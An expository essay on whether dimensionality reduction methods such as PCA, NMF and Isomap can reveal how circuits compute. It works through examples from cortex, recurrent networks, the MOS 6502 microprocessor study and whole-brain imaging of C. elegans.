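# Whether dimensionality reduction of large activity recordings can show how a circuit computes

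## What dimensionality reduction does, and what an explanation of a circuit contains

Dimensionality reduction is a family of statistical methods that describe each sample in a dataset with far fewer numbers than were measured, while keeping some chosen property of the data, such as how widely the samples spread or which of them lie close together. Neuroscientists apply these methods to recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons, and AI researchers apply them to the activations of artificial neural networks, which are the values that a network's internal elements take on a given input. The result is usually a plot in two or three dimensions, in which the samples form a line, a loop or a few clumps.

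The plots are often surprisingly orderly. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience’s red herring?*, recalls that from the early 2000s neuroscientists kept finding that a few components accounted for most of the activity of dozens to hundreds of neurons, in circuits as different as the locust's olfactory system and the primate prefrontal cortex. Many researchers came to hope that the circuit computes with these few dimensions, so that a plot of them would show how it does its task. To judge that hope, we need to know what the methods compute and what an explanation of a circuit would have to contain.

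### A recording as a cloud of points

A circuit here can be a patch of cortex, a worm's nervous system, a computer chip or a layer of a language model. A unit is one recorded element of it: a neuron, a transistor, an artificial neuron. Suppose a researcher records N units at T moments. The recording is then a table X with T rows and N columns. Each column is the history of one unit. Each row holds the activity of every unit at one moment, and its N numbers can serve as the coordinates of a single point in a space with one axis per unit. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, calls that point the state of the nervous system; the fuller name is the population state. As time passes the point moves and traces a trajectory. (For an artificial network that handles separate inputs, the rows can be inputs instead of moments.)

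Dimensionality reduction works because recorded neurons rarely vary independently. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, describes three neurons whose firing rates, plotted as a point in three dimensions, always lie on one tilted plane. Two coordinates on that plane then specify the neurons' state as well as the three rates do.

Before any of the mathematics, the analyst has to choose the length of a time step, and this choice affects how many dimensions the data seem to have. Spikes from different neurons seldom coincide to the millisecond, so with short steps the columns of X look nearly unrelated and the data fill many dimensions, but with steps of half a second the same neurons look well coordinated. Humphries tried this on 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia* and found that the number of dimensions needed for 80% or 90% of the variance fell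 as the time step grew. A statement like "this population is eight-dimensional" therefore depends on the chosen time step as well as on the neurons.

### Principal component analysis, step by step

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard method, and most others are easiest to understand as departures from it. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (Shlens, 2014) introduces it with the example of a ball on a spring, which moves back and forth along one line. An experimenter who does not know this films the ball with three cameras at odd angles, each recording two coordinates 120 times a second. Ten minutes of film yield 72,000 samples of six numbers each. PCA recovers the line from these samples, so one number per sample is enough to describe the motion.

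The first step is to centre the data by subtracting each unit's mean over the recording, x̄ᵢ, from its activity. This gives the centred table X꜀, whose points have their mean at the origin.

The second step is to form the N × N covariance matrix, C = (1/T) X꜀ᵀX꜀. The entry in row i and column j is the average, over time, of (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)(xⱼ(t) − x̄ⱼ). The diagonal entries are the variances of the units, and the off-diagonal entries measure how much two units rise and fall together.

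Next comes the search for directions. Take any direction w of length one. The spread of the cloud along w is wᵀCw, and PCA asks for the w that makes this as large as possible. Maximising wᵀCw under the condition wᵀw = 1, with a Lagrange multiplier λ, gives

Cw = λw.

So w must be an eigenvector of C, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀCw = λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The second is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. Because C is symmetric, a single eigenvector calculation gives all the components.

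The last step is to project the population state onto each component. Its score on component k is zₖ(t) = Σᵢ qᵢₖ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ), where qᵢₖ is the weight of unit i in that component. Keeping the first d scores reduces a T by N table of numbers to one of T by d. Among all flat d-dimensional summaries, this one also gives the smallest squared error in reconstructing the original data, equal to the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

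Shlens states that the method assumes linearity, meaning that every component is a weighted sum of units, and that the components are at right angles to one another. Its most consequential assumption is that the directions with the largest variance contain the dynamics of interest. This is reasonable for the spring, because the ball swings widely and the camera noise is small, but it may not hold for a brain. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) point out in *The geometry of cognition* that the leading components of cortical activity can reflect changes that occur in every condition, such as the progress of a trial, while the task variables are represented in other components.

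Researchers often boil the list of eigenvalues down to one number, the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ².

For eigenvalues 8, 1 and 1, the square of the sum is 10² = 100 and the sum of squares is 64 + 1 + 1 = 66, so the ratio is about 1.5. Three equal eigenvalues would give 3, and a single non-zero one would give 1. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, not how many directions the circuit needs. All three directions in the example contain activity, and the ratio does not show what any of them is for.

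### What the relatives of PCA keep and discard

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table by a sum of patterns in which every weight and every score is zero or positive. Because no pattern can cancel another, the patterns tend to resemble parts of a whole, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. However, the patterns are no longer at right angles or in a natural order of importance, and the method cannot directly represent a unit dropping below its baseline.

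Demixed PCA uses labels for variables such as the stimulus and the decision, which ordinary PCA ignores. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 832 prefrontal neurons in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016). The recordings came from monkeys that compared two vibrations on a fingertip. The first six ordinary components held 69% of the variance, but stimulus, decision and elapsed time remained mixed within them. Demixed PCA first averages the data so that one table varies only with the stimulus, another only with the decision, and so on. For the stimulus table Xₛ, it then finds a decoder D, which compresses the full data X, and a separate encoder F, which expands the result, so as to minimise ‖Xₛ − FDX‖². The method keeps the variance associated with each labelled variable. Trial-to-trial variation goes into a noise term, and unlabelled variables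 get no components of their own.

Isomap follows curves in the data by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, measuring the distance between any two points along the links, and laying the points out to preserve those distances. It is designed to discard straight-line distances through the surrounding space. Dyer and Kording illustrate the difference between PCA and Isomap with three datasets that share the same principal components: an oval cloud, several overlapping clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur drawn in one stroke. PCA cannot distinguish them, but Isomap would unroll the dinosaur into a line.

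UMAP also starts from neighbours, but it is mainly designed to keep nearby points close together, so the distances between far-apart groups on a UMAP plot mean little. Bayones and colleagues warn that such plots can distort geometry and even make separate groups look continuous, and they ask for checks across different settings of the method. More specialised tools include jPCA, which fits rotations.

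### Embedding dimension and intrinsic dimension

Perich asks the reader to print an article on a sheet of paper and fold the sheet into an origami crane. Describing the crane's shape takes three straight axes, and all three are needed to show that its wings lie on opposite sides of its body. But two coordinates are still enough to locate a word on the paper, and one has to unfold the sheet to read the text. PCA would recover the crane's three-dimensional shape but would not help anyone read the article.

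The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the data, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a state on the surface where the data lie. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use a ring as their example. One angle locates any point on the ring, so its intrinsic dimension is one. Its embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat and three or more if it is warped. The two dimensions also differ in real recordings of grid cells, whose activity fills about six straight dimensions but lies on a two-dimensional torus. Since linear methods like PCA can find only the embedding dimension, a high count from PCA does not rule out a simple curved structure.

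Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the activity encodes, and the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes them. This is sensible because extra embedding dimensions make more readouts possible. Suppose a downstream neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and fires above a threshold. If the population states lie on a straight line, the neuron can pick out one end of the line but never the middle. If they lie on an arc, it can pick out the middle too. But downstream neurons may not perform these readouts, and Jazayeri and Ostojic concede that direct evidence is lacking for the simplest version of their proposal, in which brain areas read different variables along directions at right angles.

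Estimates of shape also depend on the definition of distance. Marchetti (2026), in *Beyond Explained Variance*, reanalysed nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. Two principal components accounted for about 94% of the variance, and the teeth seemed to clump in the plot. Marchetti found a ring using t-SNE, a neighbour-preserving method similar to UMAP, and concluded that the intrinsic dimension is one. The ring appeared when t-SNE used cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two points from the origin, but not when it used ordinary distance.

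That is a reason to be cautious about the ring too. Cosine distance ignores how far each point lies from the centre, so a centred, nearly flat cloud with points all around the centre becomes a circle, whatever its original shape. The teeth illustrate how little one can infer about shape from the 94% of variance, but they are weaker evidence that the shape is a ring.

The word "manifold" refers to the line, ring, sheet or other surface on or near which the population states lie. Bayones and colleagues argue that researchers should call a set of axes from PCA a subspace, and call it a manifold only when further evidence shows that the geometry recurs across sessions or animals, has curved or topological structure that a linear projection does not capture, and constrains what the population does. The constraint is the hardest of these to establish from a recording alone.

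### What an explanation has to contain

David Marr argued in his 1982 book *Vision* that understanding an information-processing machine takes three levels of description. The computational level describes what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level describes how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level describes which physical parts carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, which computes addition. It might represent numbers in decimal digits and carry from right to left, or work in binary, and either procedure could run on toothed wheels or transistors.

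At these levels, an explanation of how a recorded circuit computes has to name the variables the circuit uses, the operations it performs on them, and the connections that carry out those operations. It also has to predict correctly how the output changes under a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the activity or the connections. Suppose an animal keeps track of its position in the dark. The variable is position, and the operation is to add speed multiplied by elapsed time to the current estimate. Some connections must hold that estimate steady while others feed in the speed. If this explanation is right, pushing the estimate one metre forward should make the animal stop one metre short of its goal.

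Dimensionality reduction helps mostly with the first demand. A clean plot can suggest a variable, and the way trajectories bend or converge can narrow down the operations. The table X doesn't include connections, and it includes perturbations only if someone made them during the recording. In *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, Fehrman and Meliza (2025) note that many tools for finding manifolds are correlational, and they propose a way to go beyond correlation. They simulated a network of spiking neurons trained to classify handwritten digits, compressed its activity, and then chose the input images moment by moment to steer the compressed state along a preset path. The steering worked in simulation. In an animal, the experimenter would then check whether behaviour followed the path.

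### A component with 99% of the variance and no effect

A circuit of two units is enough to show how far variance and use can come apart. Let s and r be independent signals with mean zero. The variance of s is 100 and the variance of r is 1. Both units carry both signals:

x₁ = (s + r)/√2 and x₂ = (s − r)/√2.

The circuit's output is y = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Substituting the two expressions gives y = r, so the output depends only on r.

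PCA finds the eigenvectors of the units' covariance matrix. Each unit has variance (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, and their covariance is (100 − 1)/2 = 49.5, so the eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 100, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1. The first component explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, and the participation ratio is 1.02. By the usual standards the population is one-dimensional, and that dimension is s. Yet the first component has zero correlation with the output, and removing it would leave the output unchanged. Removing the second component, which explains only 1% of the variance, would make the output constant.

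A second circuit has the same two units but one sign changed in the output, so that y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. This circuit computes s. The recording of its two units is identical to the recording from the first circuit, and so is every plot made from it.

In this example, the researcher could also record the output and see which component it follows. That fails when the task makes the two signals vary together. If r equaled s/10 throughout the experiment, the variances would still be 100 and 1, but the first circuit's output would track s perfectly, and a single component would hold all the variance and predict the output without error. Only perturbing the circuit or inspecting the output weights would reveal that adding the same amount to both units doesn't change the output.

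Real networks are less extreme, but Hawes and Nolan (2026) describe a similar case in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*. They trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, to control a simulated agent that runs along a track and must stop in a reward zone. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to compute the agent's location from its speed. The first two principal components formed a loop that mapped onto positions along the track. When Hawes and Nolan clamped these components at the values they take near the reward zone, the agent stopped all along the track. When they clamped them at values from far outside the zone, it did not stop at all.

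These results support the compressed picture, but clamping the sixth component, which held 4.1% of the variance, cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. Clamping can mislead by forcing a network into states it never normally visits, but Hawes and Nolan found that the activity stayed on its usual manifold and the units stayed within their usual range. The agent they studied most closely needed 15 components to collect more than 99% of its rewards, and more than 35 at speeds unlike those in training.

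To find out what the small components did, Hawes and Nolan had to examine the connections. They split the table of connection weights into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. The two strongest patterns produced the position loop. They then changed the agent's speed for one time step. The network's position estimate went wrong but recovered one step later. When they kept only the two strongest patterns, the estimate no longer recovered. The many weak patterns were correcting errors in the loop. A plot of the first two components shows the position estimate very well, but it does not show that the estimate needs constant correction.

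### Two ways to read the same plot

Humphries distinguishes two beliefs that researchers may hold about such plots, often without saying which. On the weak principle, dimensionality reduction is a convenient tool that condenses thousands of columns into a few, averages away fluctuations peculiar to single neurons, and helps people see what information is present. On the strong principle, the circuit computes with those few dimensions. The neurons together implement a low-dimensional system, and there are so many of them because single neurons are fragile and noisy. On this view, a neuron that fires before a mouse turns left does so because it contributes heavily to the trajectory that means "left", not because it is a "left" neuron by itself.

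Fehrman and Meliza express nearly the same contrast in two equations. In the descriptive view (zₜ = Gxₜ), the researcher calculates the summary z from the activity x. In the generative view (xₜ = Fzₜ + εₜ), the activity is a noisy expression of an underlying z. Either equation can be fitted to the same data, so a good fit does not show which view applies.

Humphries therefore collects evidence for the strong principle from outside dimensionality reduction. Neurons' activity is correlated, and the correlations sometimes stay stable for hours. In the leech, the same neurons take part in both swimming and crawling. Destroying a few neurons often leaves a circuit's dynamics intact. Decoders can recover movements from the compressed signal alone. Monkeys that steered a cursor with their motor cortex relearned the task more easily when the experimenters kept the new mapping within the existing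 low-dimensional space than when they moved it outside.

This evidence varies considerably in strength. Correlation shows little beyond redundancy. Successful decoding shows that information is present, but in the two-unit circuit above one could decode s perfectly even though the output does not depend on it. The cursor experiment is stronger evidence, because the experimenters imposed changes and the low-dimensional space predicted which ones would be hard to learn. But what the animal can readily learn is a different question from how the circuit produces an ordinary movement.

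Humphries objects that the strong principle leaves several facts unexplained. One survey sorted the neurons of mouse cortex into 117 types, yet model networks with no cell types reproduce the same low-dimensional dynamics. Single neurons perform logic-like operations within their branches, and some sensory neurons time their spikes to within tens of microseconds. If only the shared signal matters, it is unclear what these features are for. A defender of the principle can answer that the tissue uses them to produce the shared signal. That may well be right, but then the shared signal describes the algorithmic level at best, and the implementation still needs explaining.

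Humphries also suggests a direct test, which is to record more and more neurons from the same population and count the dimensions needed for a fixed share of the variance. The count should keep climbing under the weak principle and level off under the strong principle. The test is useful, but the count can also level off when the output doesn't use the signal being measured. If the two-unit circuit gained a thousand more units, each carrying the same mixtures of s and r, the count for 95% of the variance would stay at one, and that dimension would reflect a signal that the output never uses.

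Humphries concludes that the brain has both kinds of circuit. The evidence for truly low-dimensional ones is strongest in systems that control simple movements or track simple quantities such as head direction. In those systems the quantity itself has few dimensions, so any circuit that tracked it faithfully would probably yield a low count, whatever its mechanism.

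## A microprocessor: a complete recording of a machine that is fully understood

When neuroscientists compress a recording from cortex, they cannot check the result against the right answer, because nobody knows how the cortex does the task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem by studying a computer chip instead of an animal. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple I and the Atari game console, because engineers know what every part of it does. If the usual methods of neuroscience can explain a circuit from its activity, they should work on this one.

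A project called Visual6502 had already stripped the packaging from the chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced how its 3,510 transistors connect. (A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between the other two.) A simulation based on this wiring is accurate enough to run commercial games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall with nobody at the controls, so they observed the games booting rather than being played. They could read the state of every transistor at every step, about 1.5 gigabytes per second, which is far more complete than any recording of a mammal's brain.

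### What a correct explanation of the chip contains

The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into control signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. Registers hold the numbers in use, one byte each, and an arithmetic logic unit combines them. In Jonas and Kording's example, one instruction adds the contents of registers A and B. The decoder enables the arithmetic logic unit, which adds the two numbers and stores the result. The next instruction might write that result to memory.

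Each part has an explanation of its own. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which consists of one-bit adders, one per binary column. A one-bit adder takes a digit A, a digit B and a carry C from the column to its right. It produces a sum digit S and a new carry K, such that

A + B + C = S + 2K.

So S is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and K is 1 when at least two of them are. A handful of logic gates can do this, and each gate needs only a few transistors.

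This account covers all of Marr's levels, from the addition itself to the switches that carry it out. It also predicts the effects of perturbations. For example, blocking the carry from the fourth column into the fifth should make 15 + 1 come out as 0 instead of 16.

### Six components and 25 known signals

Jonas and Kording applied non-negative matrix factorisation, in which weights cannot be negative, to the first 100,000 time steps of the Space Invaders run. They kept six components, each with a trace of its strength over time. They chose six by hand because it gave the most interpretable results, so the number is not a finding about the chip.

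The six traces had a clear, repetitive structure. To interpret them, Jonas and Kording correlated each one with 25 signals inside the chip whose purpose they knew. One trace followed the clock, the regular pulse that synchronizes the chip's parts. Another followed the clock's opposite phase, half a cycle later. A third followed the read-write line, which indicates whether the chip is reading from memory or writing to it.

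Jonas and Kording showed the most interpretable of 150 correlations between six components and 25 signals, but the match with the clock is unlikely to be luck, because the 6502 does run on a two-phase clock. The method may have contributed to the neat split between the phases. Some transistors are on while the clock is high and others while it is low, and without negative weights these two groups need separate components, whereas PCA could have covered both with one.

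### Why the matches explain so little

Neuroscientists usually take a match like this as a sign that the variable matters to the brain, and the chip certainly depends on its clock and read-write line. But components that followed these signals perfectly would not reveal whether the chip was adding or subtracting. If a short program loads a number, adds a second number to it and stores the result, replacing the addition with a subtraction leaves both signals unchanged, because the two instructions take the same number of clock cycles on the 6502.

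The chip cannot run without its clock, so this failure differs from that of the two-unit circuit in the previous section, whose largest component had no effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour, and its causal role is the operation it performs. The clock is causally relevant to every instruction, but it has the same role in all of them, which is to keep time, so it cannot explain how one instruction differs from another.

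Perturbing the chip does not automatically reveal what its parts do either. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. These 186 belong to simple parts such as adders, and one game happened to need them during booting when the others did not, so it would be wrong to label some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

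### Would a better recording or a better method have found the adder?

Jonas and Kording offer several reasons for the failure. They recorded the chip only while it was booting, so the data missed much of what it can do. Their method was linear, but transistors depend on one another nonlinearly. The chip is also a hierarchy of parts, which six components side by side cannot represent.

Recording more games would probably not have helped much. The adder was almost certainly busy during booting, since the 6502 also uses it to calculate memory addresses, and the clock would run during any other game too. A program that repeats one addition with different numbers would work better. The clock does the same thing on every repetition, so the researcher can subtract it out, and whatever still varies must depend on the numbers. That would narrow the search to the adder and the registers and wires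 around it. Jonas and Kording similarly think their lesion experiment would have meant more if the chip had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. But a researcher would have to suspect that the chip adds before writing such a program.

The complaint about linearity is only half right, because a linear method can find a one-bit adder, but in the component that dimensionality reduction normally discards. Suppose a recording contains all five of the adder's signals, and that A, B and C are independent and equally often 0 and 1. Each signal then has a variance of 1/4. A, B, C and S are uncorrelated with one another, while K has a covariance of 1/8 with each input and −1/8 with S. The eigenvalues of this covariance matrix are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is proportional to (1, 1, 1, −1, −2), with the signals in the order A, B, C, S, K. The variance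 in that direction is zero, so A + B + C − S − 2K never changes, which is the adder's equation.

The adder's equation would be much harder to spot in the full recording. Wang and Kording (2022) returned to the same chip in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* and found that some transistors have nearly identical histories over short periods. Every identical pair adds another direction with no variance, and when many directions share the eigenvalue zero, PCA can return any mixture of them. The adder's equation would probably be mixed with many trivial ones. Even the unmixed equation would not show which signals are inputs and which are outputs.

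If the outgoing carry K is missing from the data, no linear relation is left among the signals A, B, C and S. They take only eight of their sixteen possible combinations, because the number of ones among them is always even. Isomap, a nonlinear method that follows chains of near neighbours, would find no curve or sheet to unroll, because each of these eight states differs from six of the others in exactly two signals and from the seventh in all four. An algorithm that searched directly for logical rules could find the even-number rule, although 3,510 transistors form about six trillion groups of four.

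A hierarchical method might have got further, since a byte-wide adder repeats a similar small circuit eight times. Jonas and Kording had tried something related on the wiring around three of the registers. Their algorithm sorted the transistors into types by their connections, and the types made some sense. One contained transistors that store the chip's state, and two others contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. But to recognise even a well-chosen group of transistors as an adder, a researcher still has to identify its inputs and outputs and compare them with the rules of addition.

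### Later work on the same chip

People have reverse engineered the 6502 from its structure rather than from recordings of its activity. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Balazs' schematic and documents*, Balazs Beregnyei derived a schematic from a photograph of the chip and wrote notes on its circuits. This requires knowing what a logic gate looks like in silicon, and neuroscientists have no equivalent knowledge of the brain.

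Wang and Kording tested whether a neural network could learn to infer from the chip's activity which transistors affect which others. To find the true causal pairs, they perturbed every transistor with a distinct history and looked for changes in the others within the next half-cycle of the clock. In one stretch of the recording, only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. They then trained the network to recognise causal pairs from unperturbed activity in half of the chip, and tested it on the other half. Its average precision on Donkey Kong was 0.48. Average precision is high when the true causal pairs come near the top of the network's ranking, and 1 is perfect. Correlation and Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another signal's future, both scored 0.13. The network did about as well on the other two games, which were not used in training.

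That is a real improvement, but the training depended on thousands of perturbations with known results, which nobody can yet supply for a brain. It also produces only a list of which transistors affect which others, without grouping them into an adder or a decoder. The perturbations also showed that a transistor's effect can depend on the state of the rest of the machine, which makes it harder to infer function from a wiring diagram. Disturbing one particular transistor changed many others at one moment, but only a few or almost none at two earlier moments, even though the wiring was the same.

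Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, describes a method that could identify the adder. A researcher would vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with small groups of transistors to identify the logic gates, and then with larger circuits. Setting a circuit's inputs and observing its outputs would reveal its function, and the wiring diagram would show how the circuits fit together. In principle this should work on the 6502, and it doesn't use dimensionality reduction. Benster doubts that it would work on the brain, because nobody knows whether the brain divides into modules in this way.

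### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording want neuroscientists to test their methods on complex systems that are already understood before trusting them on a brain. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends this approach for tinnitus research. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (2026) applies it by comparing methods on simulated populations of 100 neurons driven by a known three-dimensional linear system. Such a benchmark can show which method recovers the system best, but not whether real circuits contain such a system, because the researchers built the three dimensions into the simulation. The chip is a harsher test because nobody designed it to suit the methods.

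A common objection is that a chip is too unlike a brain for the failure to matter. Engineers designed it, it is deterministic, its transistors are either on or off, and it has few spare parts. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, focuses on the design. Engineers build computers in independent layers so that the same software can run on different hardware, so there is little reason to expect a transistor's activity to correspond to anything in a game. In brains and trained neural networks, learning gradually adjusts the connections according to how well the whole system performs, and the essay suggests that this ties internal activity more closely to the outside world. Its examples include the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" found in human brains, and units in language models that researchers can turn up or down with predictable effects.

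Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip has one type of transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. It also has no randomness, and the experimenter can change anything in it. They add that brains, like the chip, have modules, and that brain rhythms may act as clocks. They agree that one should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, but see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

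Their reply works better for noise and size than for redundancy. Condensing many units into a few components makes sense when the units share a signal and can stand in for one another, and some neural circuits do keep working after losing a few neurons. In the chip, 44% of the transistors are indispensable to all three games. A compressed summary should therefore capture more of what matters in a brain than in the chip. But the essay's examples mostly show that meaningful variables are easier to find in brains and trained networks. The methods also found meaningful variables in the chip, but missed the operations. The essay concedes that nobody can explain a brain or a language model as crisply as they can explain how turning a key starts an engine.

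Some of the differences between the chip and the brain also make the brain harder to understand. Benster describes an experiment on larval zebrafish in which Vladimirov and colleagues destroyed small groups of neurons whose activity had tracked the animal's swimming. The effects varied widely, and the fish swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), a question session with the public, Jonas acknowledged that the chip cannot recover from damage as nervous systems do. He added that the chip's limited complexity and behaviour may make it much more like the worm *C. elegans* than like a mouse or a human.

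## The worm C. elegans: whole-brain activity beside a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, about a millimetre long, is the closest living counterpart to the fully mapped microprocessor. It has only 302 neurons, each with a name, such as AVA or RIM, and nearly the same position and connections in every worm. In 1986, biologists published the first map of all its synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. Researchers can engineer the worm's neurons to glow more brightly when calcium enters them, which happens when they are active. Because the worm is transparent, a microscope can then film most of the neurons in its head at once.

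The worm's wiring diagram is less informative than the chip's. It shows which neurons touch and at how many points, but often not whether a contact excites or inhibits, or how strongly. The functions of many neurons are still unknown after decades of work with the diagram, as Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*. Recordings of activity might supply the missing information.

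### A loop that follows the worm's actions

For *Global Brain Dynamics Embed the Motor Command Sequence of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), Kato, Kaplan and colleagues immobilised five worms and filmed each for 18 minutes at about 2.85 frames per second. They detected 107 to 131 neurons per worm, or 55% to 67% of those they expected in the imaged region.

They applied PCA to the time derivatives of the neurons' traces, which measure how fast each neuron's calcium is rising or falling. They then summed each component's scores over time to plot the trajectory. Since PCA is linear, this sum is essentially a weighted sum of the original traces:

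∫ Σᵢ qᵢₖ (dxᵢ/dt) dt = Σᵢ qᵢₖ xᵢ(t) + constant.

Using the derivatives shifts the principal components towards neurons that change together at sharp transitions. Kato and colleagues chose them because the resulting trajectories were better organised. The same laboratory later used the traces and their derivatives together, which Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Nested Neuronal Dynamics Orchestrate a Behavioral Hierarchy across Timescales*, call less biased.

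The first three components explained 65% of the variance. The first gave opposite signs to two groups of neurons, one including AVA, which promotes backward crawling, and the other including AVB, which promotes forward crawling. Head motor neurons contributed heavily to the second and third. In all five worms, the population state followed a similar loop, always in the same direction.

An immobilised worm shows no behaviour to compare with the loop, so Kato and colleagues filmed selected neurons in freely crawling worms. About 90% of reversals came with a detectable rise in the activity of the RIM neurons. Activity in the SMDV neurons rose when a reversal ended in a turn towards the belly, but not when it ended in a turn towards the back. In the immobilised worms, the researchers divided each cycle into four phases, according to whether activity in the left AVA neuron was low, rising, high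 or falling. The low phase corresponded to forward crawling, and the rising and high phases to reversal. The falling phase came in two kinds, which differed in which head neurons were active and corresponded to the two turns. The loop therefore follows the sequence a free worm performs when it changes course: crawling forward, slowing down, reversing, turning and crawling forward again.

PCA found the loop, but these labels came from individual neurons that biologists could already identify. Someone with only a recording from a chip or a mouse cortex has no list of known components to take labels from.

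Immobilisation does not seem to have created the pattern, because *Sensorimotor integration in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2018) cites recordings of freely crawling worms with similar correlations across the brain. Immobilisation did lengthen the high phase, probably because the worm kept attempting a reversal it could not carry out.

The 65% figure is less general. In *A framework for analyzing global Caenorhabditis elegans neural activity*, Rusu, Cecere and colleagues (2026) recorded worms while pulses of edible bacteria flowed past their noses. The first three components accounted for only about 37% of the variance. Kato's worms were in constant conditions, and that analysis used the derivatives of neural activity, so the two figures are compatible. Rusu and colleagues prefer an eight-dimensional map in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits tree-like hierarchies. Each point on their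 map represents a neuron rather than a population state.

Part of the case Rusu and colleagues make against PCA is weak. They define the distance between two neurons as 2(1 − r²), where r is the correlation of their traces, so the distance is zero when the traces always move in opposite directions. PCA gives such neurons opposite weights. The comparison with PCA counts this as an error, although the opposition between forward and backward neurons was the clearest feature of Kato's first component. Rusu and colleagues also compared eight-dimensional flat and hyperbolic maps built from the same distances, which is a fairer test.

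### The order of actions and the cause of a switch

The loop explains a good deal about the order of the worm's actions. A turn usually follows a reversal because the state has to pass through the reversal part of the loop to reach the turns. The path also depends on its history, since the preceding fall partly predicts which of two kinds of rise will come next. When Kato and colleagues alternated the oxygen level between 21% and 4%, the loop kept its shape, but the state spent more time in the reversal part at 21%. In *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands* (2019), Brennan and Proekt used the five original recordings to build a model that forecasts motor commands across individual worms.

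None of this identifies the neurons or synapses that start a reversal. AVA looks like a candidate because it has one of the largest weights in the first component and takes part in every cycle. Kato and colleagues tested it by giving AVA a channel that silences it when the worm absorbs histamine. Freely moving worms stopped reversing, but in immobilised worms the loop continued almost unchanged, apart from a shorter high phase.

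Worms with AVA silenced that were free to move still made turns, and 32 of 47 turns followed a long slowdown or pause. RIM, which normally fires only during reversals, was active during these pauses. The brain apparently still issued the reversal command, but it did not reach the body. So AVA is necessary for the reversal movement but largely unnecessary for the cycle. AVA's weight in the component could not have shown this, because a neuron that generates a signal can have the same weight as one that passes it on.

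Kato and colleagues call for perturbing other neurons, and combinations of neurons, to find out what causes the dynamics. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) cites experiments of this kind, in which inhibiting several highly connected neurons at once did disrupt the brain-wide correlations. This suggests that the cycle depends on a group of neurons that can partly compensate for one another.

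### Stimulating one neuron at a time

PCA also cannot show the direction of influence between two neurons, because it starts from a covariance matrix in which the entry for AVE and AVA equals the entry for AVA and AVE. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured direction by experiment. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light, aimed a laser at one neuron every 30 seconds, and filmed the rest. For each pair that responded, they fitted a kernel kᵢⱼ, a function that converts the activity of the stimulated neuron j into the activity of neuron i:

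ΔFᵢ(t) = (kᵢⱼ ∗ ΔFⱼ)(t).

Here ΔF is the change in fluorescence, and the asterisk denotes a sum over neuron j's recent activity, weighted by the kernel at each delay. The kernel from j to i can differ from the kernel from i to j. For instance, stimulating the right AVE neuron activated the right AVA neuron.

The atlas combines recordings from 113 worms and covers 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, 66% of those possible in the head. Randi and colleagues found a reliable response in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. They regard this as a lower bound, because their test was strict and left many pairs undecided. A signal can travel through intermediate neurons, and the responding pairs were on average 2.1 synaptic steps apart.

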